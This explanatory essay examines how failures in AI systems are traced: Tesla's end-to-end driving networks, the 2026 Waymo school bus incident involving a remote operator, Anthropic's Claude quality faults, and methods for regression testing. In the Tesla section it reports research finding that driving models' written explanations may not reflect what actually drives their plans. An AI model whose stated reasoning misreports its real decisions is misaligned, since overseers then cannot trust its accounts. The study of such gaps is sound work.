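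If such a network had been driving in Tempe, its log could have held the camera footage, the steering and braking commands, and a very large number of unnamed internal values. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer vision workshop, that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, or units of data. From these the network produces about two tokens, the next steering action and the next acceleration. He also said that Tesla had used a modular approach in the past because it was "so much easier to debug".

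Developers can still get named results from these networks. Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt Tesla's network to predict which space around the car is occupied, where other objects and road boundaries are, and what the traffic lights show. They can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he added that engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them when the car is driving, or use them only for debugging. An investigator with the recorded video and the exact version of the network could therefore, in principle, rerun the network on the video with these outputs attached and tabulate the results after the event.

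That table would be weaker evidence than Uber's. The prediction software in the Tempe car used the label, so a wrong label had a traceable effect on the predicted path. A decoded label is a side product, so it might correctly identify a pedestrian even if the network's steering depends on something else. Elluswamy said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", and called everything else auxiliary, though helpful in predicting them.

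*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested this worry on driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a route. The researchers trained the models on about 50,000 scenes, leaving out different kinds of information in different versions. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the quality of the plans, but removing facts such as the car's own recent movement and its route made them much worse. A version with neither camera images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full model. Rewarding the models for good reasoning did not fix the problem. These were fairly small research models, so the result does not prove that Tesla's explanations are disconnected from its driving. It does show that a network can produce a sensible explanation and a good plan without one causing the other.

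Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models what in a scene was affecting the car and what would have happened if, say, a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no more likely to adjust their planned routes correctly when the scene changed. This suggests that developers should test explanations and driving separately, though a comparison of so few models is not enough to show whether any particular model's explanation matches its decision.

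NVIDIA has tried to tie a driving model's written explanations to its decisions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a "chain of causation" linking a decision to its causes, with further training to make the text consistent with the route it plans. But as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the part that produces the route uses the language model's stored internal values for the whole input, including the images, as well as the written text. The route can therefore depend on something the text leaves out. Writing the explanation also takes time, which is a problem when the car needs to brake quickly. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats the reasoning stage as the main bottleneck.

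Replaying a failure can also be less exact. Tesla tests new networks on old incidents in a simulator, itself a neural network that generates the camera video. In one example Elluswamy showed, the simulator had left out a stop sign. He considered this unimportant because the scene still had the pedestrian and the dog that mattered. Such a replay may be good enough to check whether a new network keeps its distance from pedestrians, but an investigator trying to explain the original failure would not know beforehand that the stop sign was irrelevant.

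### What named results cost

Tesla argues for giving up modules on the grounds that the interfaces between them lose information. Elluswamy calls these interfaces "very leaky abstractions". He gives the example of a car waiting for chickens to cross a road, which has to notice how the birds' legs are moving. Engineers with a modular system would need to think of building a chicken leg detector, whereas an end-to-end network can use any information in the pixels. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, also list the removal of information bottlenecks as an advantage of training modules together.

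The Tempe crash supports this argument up to a point. None of the four labels could express that an object of uncertain type was crossing at walking pace, and when the label changed, the software discarded the past positions that showed the crossing. The design that gave investigators their table therefore also helped cause the crash. But Uber fixed this fault without giving up named results, by keeping the object's past positions, which are as easy to log as its label. An interface can also pass on probabilities for several labels at once. Details that nobody thought to name, like the chickens' legs, are harder to deal with.

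According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the software components in its commercial robotaxis exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The components also produce named objects and road features, which Waymo uses for safety checks while the car drives. A separate layer checks each planned route. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that engineers can separately test a component that names objects, for instance by comparing its list with the objects known to be in the scene. But Waymo trains the components together, so an update can change what the embeddings mean to all of them, and engineers cannot tell from a correct list of objects what else the embeddings carry.

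A network that predicts movement well may still need extra work before it can name objects. Waabi, another self-driving company, found that a model it had trained without human labels treated the whole scene as one entity, so people could not read from it how one road user affected another. Waabi designed a later model to separate the objects again.

It is unclear how much performance a system currently loses by keeping named results. Elluswamy argues mostly from examples. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates, but the interview includes no test results to support this. Both men were defending their employers' products. Waymo's experience shows that a company can keep some named results and still run a large driverless service. In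 a case like Tempe, its route checks could repeat Uber's mistake if they relied on the label "vehicle", but checks that used the object's position and movement would not depend on identifying it.

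## The 2026 Waymo school bus incident: a human answer inside the system

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but the software can ask a remote operator for help when a situation is ambiguous. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, one of these cars stopped for a school bus and asked an operator a question. The operator gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while pupils were getting on. There was no crash. It is much easier to see where human judgement entered the system here than in Tempe, because the operator contributed a single word, while the safety driver in Tempe was supposed to watch the road for the whole trip.

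### A one-word answer from Michigan

The main public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026). At about 7:55 a.m. the bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the side of an American school bus, were extended.

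The empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. After stopping, the Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the Waymo in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it.

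The bus had its own cameras, including some that photograph vehicles passing the stop arms, so the evidence that the answer was wrong doesn't depend on Waymo. In Tempe, Uber was the only source for the labels its software had assigned. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses have these cameras. He writes that reports in Atlanta have depended on someone catching a robotaxi illegally passing a bus.

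The question, the answer, the approximate time and the car's response are public. The NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it or why the agent said "No". The mistake is harder to diagnose because the question asks two things at once. The logged answer would be "No" whether the agent thought the vehicle was not a school bus or thought it was a school bus with its signals off.

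The other drivers may also have had an influence. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the software's question. The NTSB mentions the cars before the question but does not say that they prompted it. An agent who saw traffic passing the bus might have taken this as a sign that the bus's signals were off, though nothing published confirms this.

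The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24.

### The earlier passings and the recall

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. On 24 November 2025 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, emailed the company about 19 times the Austin school district had documented its cars passing school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked whether Waymo would stop driving while pupils were travelling, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to CBS News.

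In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) traces the fault to an update of 20 August. The software had long contained features to keep a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on. This is a case of entanglement, since a change to prediction altered the behaviour of features that had not caused this problem before.

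Waymo's engineers could find such a fault fairly quickly. The first known case was on 22 September, they identified the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November. Outsiders have only the filing's short description, which does not explain what the new prediction method was or why it had this effect.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 passings by late January. The NTSB is also looking into one on 25 March, according to Audacy. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had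 received no citations since March.

The fix may not have applied in the January incident. The new software gives priority to staying still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. If the software accepted the agent's "No" as true, it would no longer have treated the bus as one of these. The signals may have been hard to recognise anyway. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the district in December to review data on light patterns and conditions.

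### How much the answer counted

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's agents as advisers whose suggestions its software can use or reject. But Waymo has not published how the software weighs an agent's answer against its own perception, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not explain this either.

Other companies give similar assurances. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. In its own letter to the same senator, Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This kind of check guards against collisions, but it might not have helped in Austin, where the car may have had a clear path past the bus. The error was in the answer to a factual question, and the software could have confirmed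 that the road ahead was empty and still broken the law.

A simple calculation shows what investigators would need to know. Let *p* be the probability, judging from the car's sensors alone, that the bus's signals are active, and let *e* be the chance that an agent answers wrongly. If the agent says "No", and the agent's errors are unrelated to the car's, the new probability is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

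Suppose, using invented figures, that the software starts out 90 per cent sure that the signals are active. If agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time, a "No" lowers this to about 16 per cent. If they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, it lowers it only to 50 per cent. The answer should count for less if the same glare or obstruction affects both the car's software and the agent. The designers must also decide how low the probability has to be before the car moves, given that waiting delays the car by a minute or so and a mistake could kill a child.

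Waymo's software may instead simply replace its own estimate with the agent's answer. Its request for help is little indication of how uncertain it was, because Waymo wrote in its letter that the software may request help even when it could confidently proceed.

### What seven companies told a senator

The letters come from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who sent questions about remote operators to seven companies in February 2026. At the end of March he published a report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which was written by his own staff, not a Senate committee. He announced at the same time that he was preparing legislation to restrict the use of remote operators (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The companies' letters are also public, so readers can check the report against them.

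| Company | Where the operators work | Can they drive the vehicle? | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Each session, under the operator's user identification |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | Operators' proposals, in the vehicle's log; their screens |
| Motional | Nevada | No | Each interaction |
| Nuro | United States | No | Each interaction |
| Tesla | Texas, California | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | All remote actions |
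| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from an emergency tool never used outside training | Each interaction |
| Zoox | United States | No | All operator inputs |

Waymo gave the most detailed numbers, reporting about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

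An outsider cannot work out the missing figure from the others. Waymo's 400,000 paid trips a week average about 2,400 an hour. If all 70 agents were constantly busy and answered one request a minute, they would give 4,200 answers an hour, or nearly two per trip. The real rate could be anywhere below that, or higher if most answers take only a few seconds.

Markey also asked the companies about every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said there were none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Zoox pointed to its published crash reports, which would not normally cover an incident without a crash, like the one in Austin. Waymo sent its letter on 17 February, five weeks after the agent's wrong answer, but did not mention that answer. The public learned of it from the NTSB two weeks after the letter.

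Markey's staff reasonably cite the incident as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice. The possible causes they raise are less convincing. They ask whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff without American licences work in the Philippines. They also ask about connection delays. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter when the stop arms stayed out throughout the exchange. But the actual delay that morning has not been published, and a much longer one could have left an old picture on the agent's screen.

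### Asking the agent why

Investigators could ask the agent for an explanation, but psychologists have long doubted the value of such explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer a plausible cause that an onlooker might equally have guessed.

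Later experiments tested whether people would explain a choice they had never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. The others explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers found few differences between these explanations and those for real choices.

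The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped them before a second sample. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Other researchers think these results reveal less about self-knowledge than they appear to. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggest that the shoppers in the stockings study probably examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest pair if it seemed no worse. If so, position affected only the order of inspection, and the shoppers were right to say it was not their reason. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they do a task.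 Their reports become less reliable when questions come later or ask for causes.

How an interviewer asks also matters. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With that help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. So people can recover more about a decision than they first report, at least when the decision is fresh.

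An investigator speaking to the Waymo agent would have few of these advantages. The agent answers short requests from one car after another and may not clearly remember this bus. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives the agent a reason to blame the image or the wording of the request. The agent's explanation might still point to something investigators could check, such as a dark image, but it could not establish the cause by itself.

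### Making operators easier to check

Several measures would make an agent's mistakes easier to trace without relying on memory. The simplest is to ask narrower questions. Waymo could first ask the agent whether the vehicle is a school bus, and then whether its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. A wrong reply would show which fact the agent had misjudged. The second question would add a few seconds, which matters little when the car has already stopped.

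A recording of the agent's screen would show whether the stop arms were visible to the agent. May Mobility says it records operators' screens throughout their shifts, although it does not keep the raw data streamed to them after a session ends. Waymo trains its agents on playbacks of real events, so it may be able to reconstruct at least some of what an agent saw. A recording cannot establish what the agent noticed, but if the arms were not visible on the screen, the fault lay with the camera view or the software that selected it.

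A company could also ask two people the same question and keep the car still unless they agree that it may go. If each wrongly says "No" for 2 per cent of buses with active signals, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so for 0.04 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor image are likely to make the same mistake. Asking two people would also roughly double the work for that type of question, so it makes most sense for the few types where an error could be fatal.

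Error rates for individual operators would show whether the Austin answer was a rare slip or one to expect regularly. If cars sent agents queries about 1,000 stopped buses a week and agents missed active signals 1 per cent of the time, ten cars a week would get permission to drive past. Waymo says it measures agents on correctness and handling time, and Tesla has senior staff audit random cases, but neither has published an error rate. Estimating one takes a fairly large sample, because an agent who makes no mistakes on 300 test scenes could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

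Remote operators are well suited to this kind of testing because they see only a short scene on a screen and might be unable to tell a recorded bus from a live one. A loan officer, by contrast, may suspect that an invented application is a test. A company could add recorded scenes with known answers to the ordinary queue and measure how each operator performs under normal working conditions. Zoox says it regularly tests its operators but does not describe how.

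None of this would stop a wrong answer from moving a car. To prevent this, Waymo could add a rule in conventional software that keeps the car still whenever the car's perception system detects an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. The rule would limit the harm an agent could do, but it would depend on how well a neural component recognises stop arms. A false detection could leave a car blocking the road, with no one able to override the rule remotely.

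## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026: ordinary bugs hidden by a neural component

In Austin, the school bus's cameras showed that the remote agent's answer was wrong. Users of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, had no such check when some of them began to complain in August 2025 that its answers had got worse. A language model is a large neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and even a good one sometimes writes bad text. Anthropic needed several weeks to establish that three separate faults in the conventional software around the network had caused the problem.

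### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each of them. The first began on 5 August in the software that assigns requests to servers. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system shares work among servers unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first one, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

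The second fault was a wrong setting that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers identified the problem and undid the change on 2 September.

The third fault involved the code that picks each token. At each step the network produces a probability for every possible next token. Conventional code then discards the least likely tokens and picks one of the rest at random, according to their probabilities. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most likely token. One part of the calculation kept numbers to 16 bits and another to 32, so the two could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround.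 In late August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper repair and removed the workaround.

But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler for Google's chips. To save time, the code used an approximate operation to find the most likely tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent after "The capital of France is". If the code loses "Paris", it has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 5 per cent, even though the network's prediction was right.

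This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Its appearance also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the error on Google's chips and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic then switched to an exact operation, which was slightly less efficient.

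### What the tests and the complaints missed

Anthropic tests a change on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and its engineers try it out by hand. They then release it to a small group of users before everyone else, which is called a canary release. None of these steps caught the three faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, and adds that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word in a program may correct it a few lines later and still pass the test. This helps users but hides faults in the surrounding software.

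User complaints prompted the investigation, but they were hard to interpret. The faults overlapped in time and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's routine change. User reports did help later, when engineers who had already seen the compiler bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, noticed that complaints about another, Opus 3, fitted the same pattern. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

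Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle, because failed requests are easy to count, while the software that delivers answers can't distinguish a worse answer from any other. On 27 November 2026, requests to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, began failing at an unusual rate. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows that the company posted a fix within six minutes of its first public notice.

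### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The same thing happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the product. The company said the models were unaffected when other developers used them through its API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that this slightly reduced quality, but it judged the shorter pauses worth the loss. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

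On 26 March, engineers tried to reduce computing costs by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once per session, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug was in readable code, yet it got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to two Claude models for review, and the newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given all the relevant code.

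The last change was a sentence of English that Anthropic added on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model with each request. It limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

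Outsiders had tried to diagnose the decline. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Others pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little on the tests the sets shared. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the changes mainly to product choices, such as the new default.

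Anthropic later confirmed Cherny's point about the default, but it also disclosed a bug and a harmful prompt. Its account doesn't fully match Laurenzo's analysis either, because the earliest of the three changes came in March and the decline she reported began in January. There may have been another cause, or her data may have been misleading. Fortune (2026) quoted one user who welcomed the account but doubted that it addressed everything. People outside the company have no good way to settle this, because they see the model's answers but little of what produced them.

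### Why the same question gets different answers

Unlike the ten-line lending rule, a language model normally gives a different answer on a second run, because the software chooses tokens randomly. Developers can turn the randomness off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. The same question should then always get the same answer, but it often does not.

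*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment on an openly available model. Researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

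The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost because it is too small next to the huge number. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and the chip splits them up differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that point may differ. A user's answer therefore depends partly on strangers' requests, which the user cannot record.

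The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the rewritten operations, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how this work was extended to offer repeatable output in SGLang, a free program for running language models. Kroll's claim that engineers can make any computer system reproducible therefore seems to hold for language models, if someone is willing to accept slower service.

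Repeatable output would have only partly helped with Claude's faults. A misrouted request gets a good answer when it is replayed on the correct server. To reproduce the failure, engineers need a log of which server handled the request and how that server was configured. For the compiler bug, they would also need the batch size and the surrounding operations. Even an exact replay explains only one bad answer, so engineers cannot use it to determine whether a new version gives bad answers more often than the old one.

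### One run or 6,500

Suppose a programmer suspects that someone has typed €29,000 instead of €30,000 into the lending rule. She runs the rule with an income of €29,500 and no debt. If it accepts, that one run is enough to show the fault, because the rule gives the same result every time.

Suppose Claude Code completes a certain kind of task 80 per cent of the time, and a change lowers this to 78 per cent. A single failure isn't enough to detect the change, because one run in five failed before it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to test AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. It points out that an ordinary test checks whether the output equals the expected value, while a test of an agent has to estimate a probability from many runs and needs "inconclusive" as a third verdict beside pass and fail.

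Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of runs, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give for comparing two groups of students. It works equally well for two versions of a program:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs of each version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the tester is prepared to be wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall, they are 1.96 and 0.84:

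$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.1716)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

The two versions together need about 13,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the comparison would cost between $65,000 and $195,000. A company might pay that before a major release, but probably not every time it adds a line to a prompt.

Because of the square in the denominator, small effects take a very large number of runs to detect, which helps explain why the routing fault went unnoticed. Anthropic has not published how much worse the answers from the wrong servers were. Suppose they succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall rate would fall only from 80 to 79.84 per cent, and detecting that would take nearly a million runs of each version. A canary release is unlikely to supply that many. If 16 per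 cent of requests were affected, as in the worst hour, about 2,600 runs of each version would be enough.

The job is far easier if a log records which type of server handled each request. Engineers can then compare the two types directly, and a gap between 80 and 60 per cent shows up in about 80 runs of each. Better still, they can check whether each request's length suits its server, because a single mismatch proves the fault without any judgement of quality.

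Testers also need fewer runs if they give both versions the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that only the tasks where the versions disagree help to tell which is better. If they disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, about 2,000 tasks are enough to detect the fall from 80 to 78 per cent. Typically the old version alone would succeed on 120 of them and the new version alone on 80. But this depends on the results being fairly stable. If success were a matter of luck, with the same odds on every task, the versions would disagree on about a third of the tasks and the tester would need 6,500 again.

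The Amazon researchers tried their method on openly available models. Running the same model twice with the same command changed the score on 1.3 per cent of tasks, and harmless changes such as different chips raised this to as much as 2.8 per cent. Even so, the researchers could detect a fall in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points with about 20,000 tasks. Careful testing can therefore find small declines, but only if they affect the tasks in the test. Anthropic's length limit, for example, passed weeks of tests before failing a broader set.

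### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers could read the length limit as easily as any line of code, and they could log, test and remove it in minutes, but they could not tell from reading it that it would make the model worse at programming.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers on the cost of maintaining systems that learn from data, called this problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Retraining the bank's small network, which could change all its weights at once, is one example. The principle also covers changes to the training settings, the choice of data and the inputs, such as recording income after tax instead of before it.

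Entanglement can even make an improvement harmful. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes its input from another system whose figures are slightly wrong. In training, the model adjusts to the error. If the team running that system then corrects the figures without telling anyone, the model's predictions get worse. They also describe correction cascades, in which engineers train a second model to fix the first one's output for a new purpose, then a third to fix the second's. Nobody can then improve the first model without making the others less accurate.

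Conventional software has hidden dependencies too. Anthropic's engineers exposed the compiler bug by removing a workaround that they thought they no longer needed. They could then trace the bug to one operation, reproduce it in a few lines and replace the operation. With the length limit, by contrast, they found the harmful sentence by deleting sentences and measuring the results, but did not learn how a limit of 25 words between tool calls led to worse programs. Perhaps the model works better when it writes out more of its plan, but Anthropic's account includes no test of this.

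### A checkpoint between the parts

Some researchers respond by accepting that the network is entangled inside and trying to stop the effects from spreading. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose what they call symbolic seams. A seam is a checkpoint at the interface between two parts of a system. They define it as a function:

$$\varphi : T_{\text{in}} \times C^{(v)} \longrightarrow T_{\text{out}} \times \text{Status} \times \text{Trace}$$

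A result arrives in a declared format, *T*<sub>in</sub>, with named fields and permitted values. The seam checks it against version *v* of a set of written rules, *C*. It then passes on a result in another declared format, with a status such as "approved" and a trace that records the version of the rules and the evidence for the decision. This is meant to let engineers replace the part on one side without rechecking everything on the other, as long as the format and the rules stay the same.

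Their example is an office assistant that answers questions and starts procedures for employees, subject to rules on access and approval. Suppose an employee writes: "Please order laptops for the two new starters, €1,800 each." A language model turns this into a structured request, and the seam checks it and stores a record:

```
action:     purchase
item:       laptop
quantity:   1
total:      1800 EUR
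rules:      version 12
check:      total under 2000 EUR, no approval needed
outcome:    order placed
```

Now the company decides that a manager must approve any purchase over €1,500. If the model learned the old limit in training, the company has to retrain the model and test it again. If the limit is in a prompt, someone can edit the sentence, but it takes many runs to find out whether the model follows it and whether anything else has changed. With a seam, an engineer writes version 13 of the rules. She can run last year's stored requests through it and list every purchase that would now need approval. The test needs no language model and gives the same answer every time, and the change is easy to undo.

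The record also contains a mistake, because the employee wanted two laptops and the model wrote down one. Every field still has a permitted value, the arithmetic is right, and the rule gave the correct result for the figures it received. At the true total of €3,600, the order needed a manager's approval even under the old rules. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that seams make the declared interface checkable but do not guarantee all the reasoning that follows. They suggest that a format could also include statistical promises, such as that the quantity is right in 99 per cent of cases. But nobody can check such a promise on one request, so testers would again have to collect large samples.

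The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment. Claude's faults provide a rough way to judge what such checkpoints could do. Working out which part caused a failure is a separate problem, which researchers have studied experimentally.

| Fault | What changed | Could an exact check at an interface have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests on long-input servers | Routing code | Yes, by comparing the request's length with the server's type |
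| Out-of-place tokens | Server setting | Partly; Thai in an English answer is easy to detect, a wrong English word is not |
| Most likely token lost | Sampling code and compiler | Probably, by checking that the top token is still among the candidates |
| Shorter reasoning by default | Product setting | No; the setting worked as intended |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Session code | Yes, by counting deletions after each idle period |
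| Length limit | System prompt | No; the model's answers were valid but worse |

Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after the 2025 faults. A check for the lost token might have been awkward, since that bug behaved differently when engineers added debugging tools. Exact checks still work well for about half of these faults, the ones in conventional software. The length limit acted only through the network, so the company could do little to check it except measure quality.

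Schuler and colleagues also concede that training a whole system together can give better results, because the parts can adapt to one another. Tesla makes the same argument for end-to-end driving. Schuler and colleagues think the engineer has to decide where to put the boundaries between parts.

### Meta's data classifier

A working system with much the same design already exists. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes software that decides which of the company's stored data needs privacy protection. The name of a data field is often not enough to tell, because a field called "age" may hold a person's age or the time a computer should keep a temporary file.

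For each field, the classifier gathers evidence such as the code that uses it and where the data came from. Written rules settle about 85 per cent of cases within milliseconds. A language model handles the remaining 15 per cent, which takes seconds and about 400 times as much computing. Both produce results in the same format: a category, a confidence score, a trace of the evidence, any rule that matched, and the versions of the rules, the prompt and the evidence.

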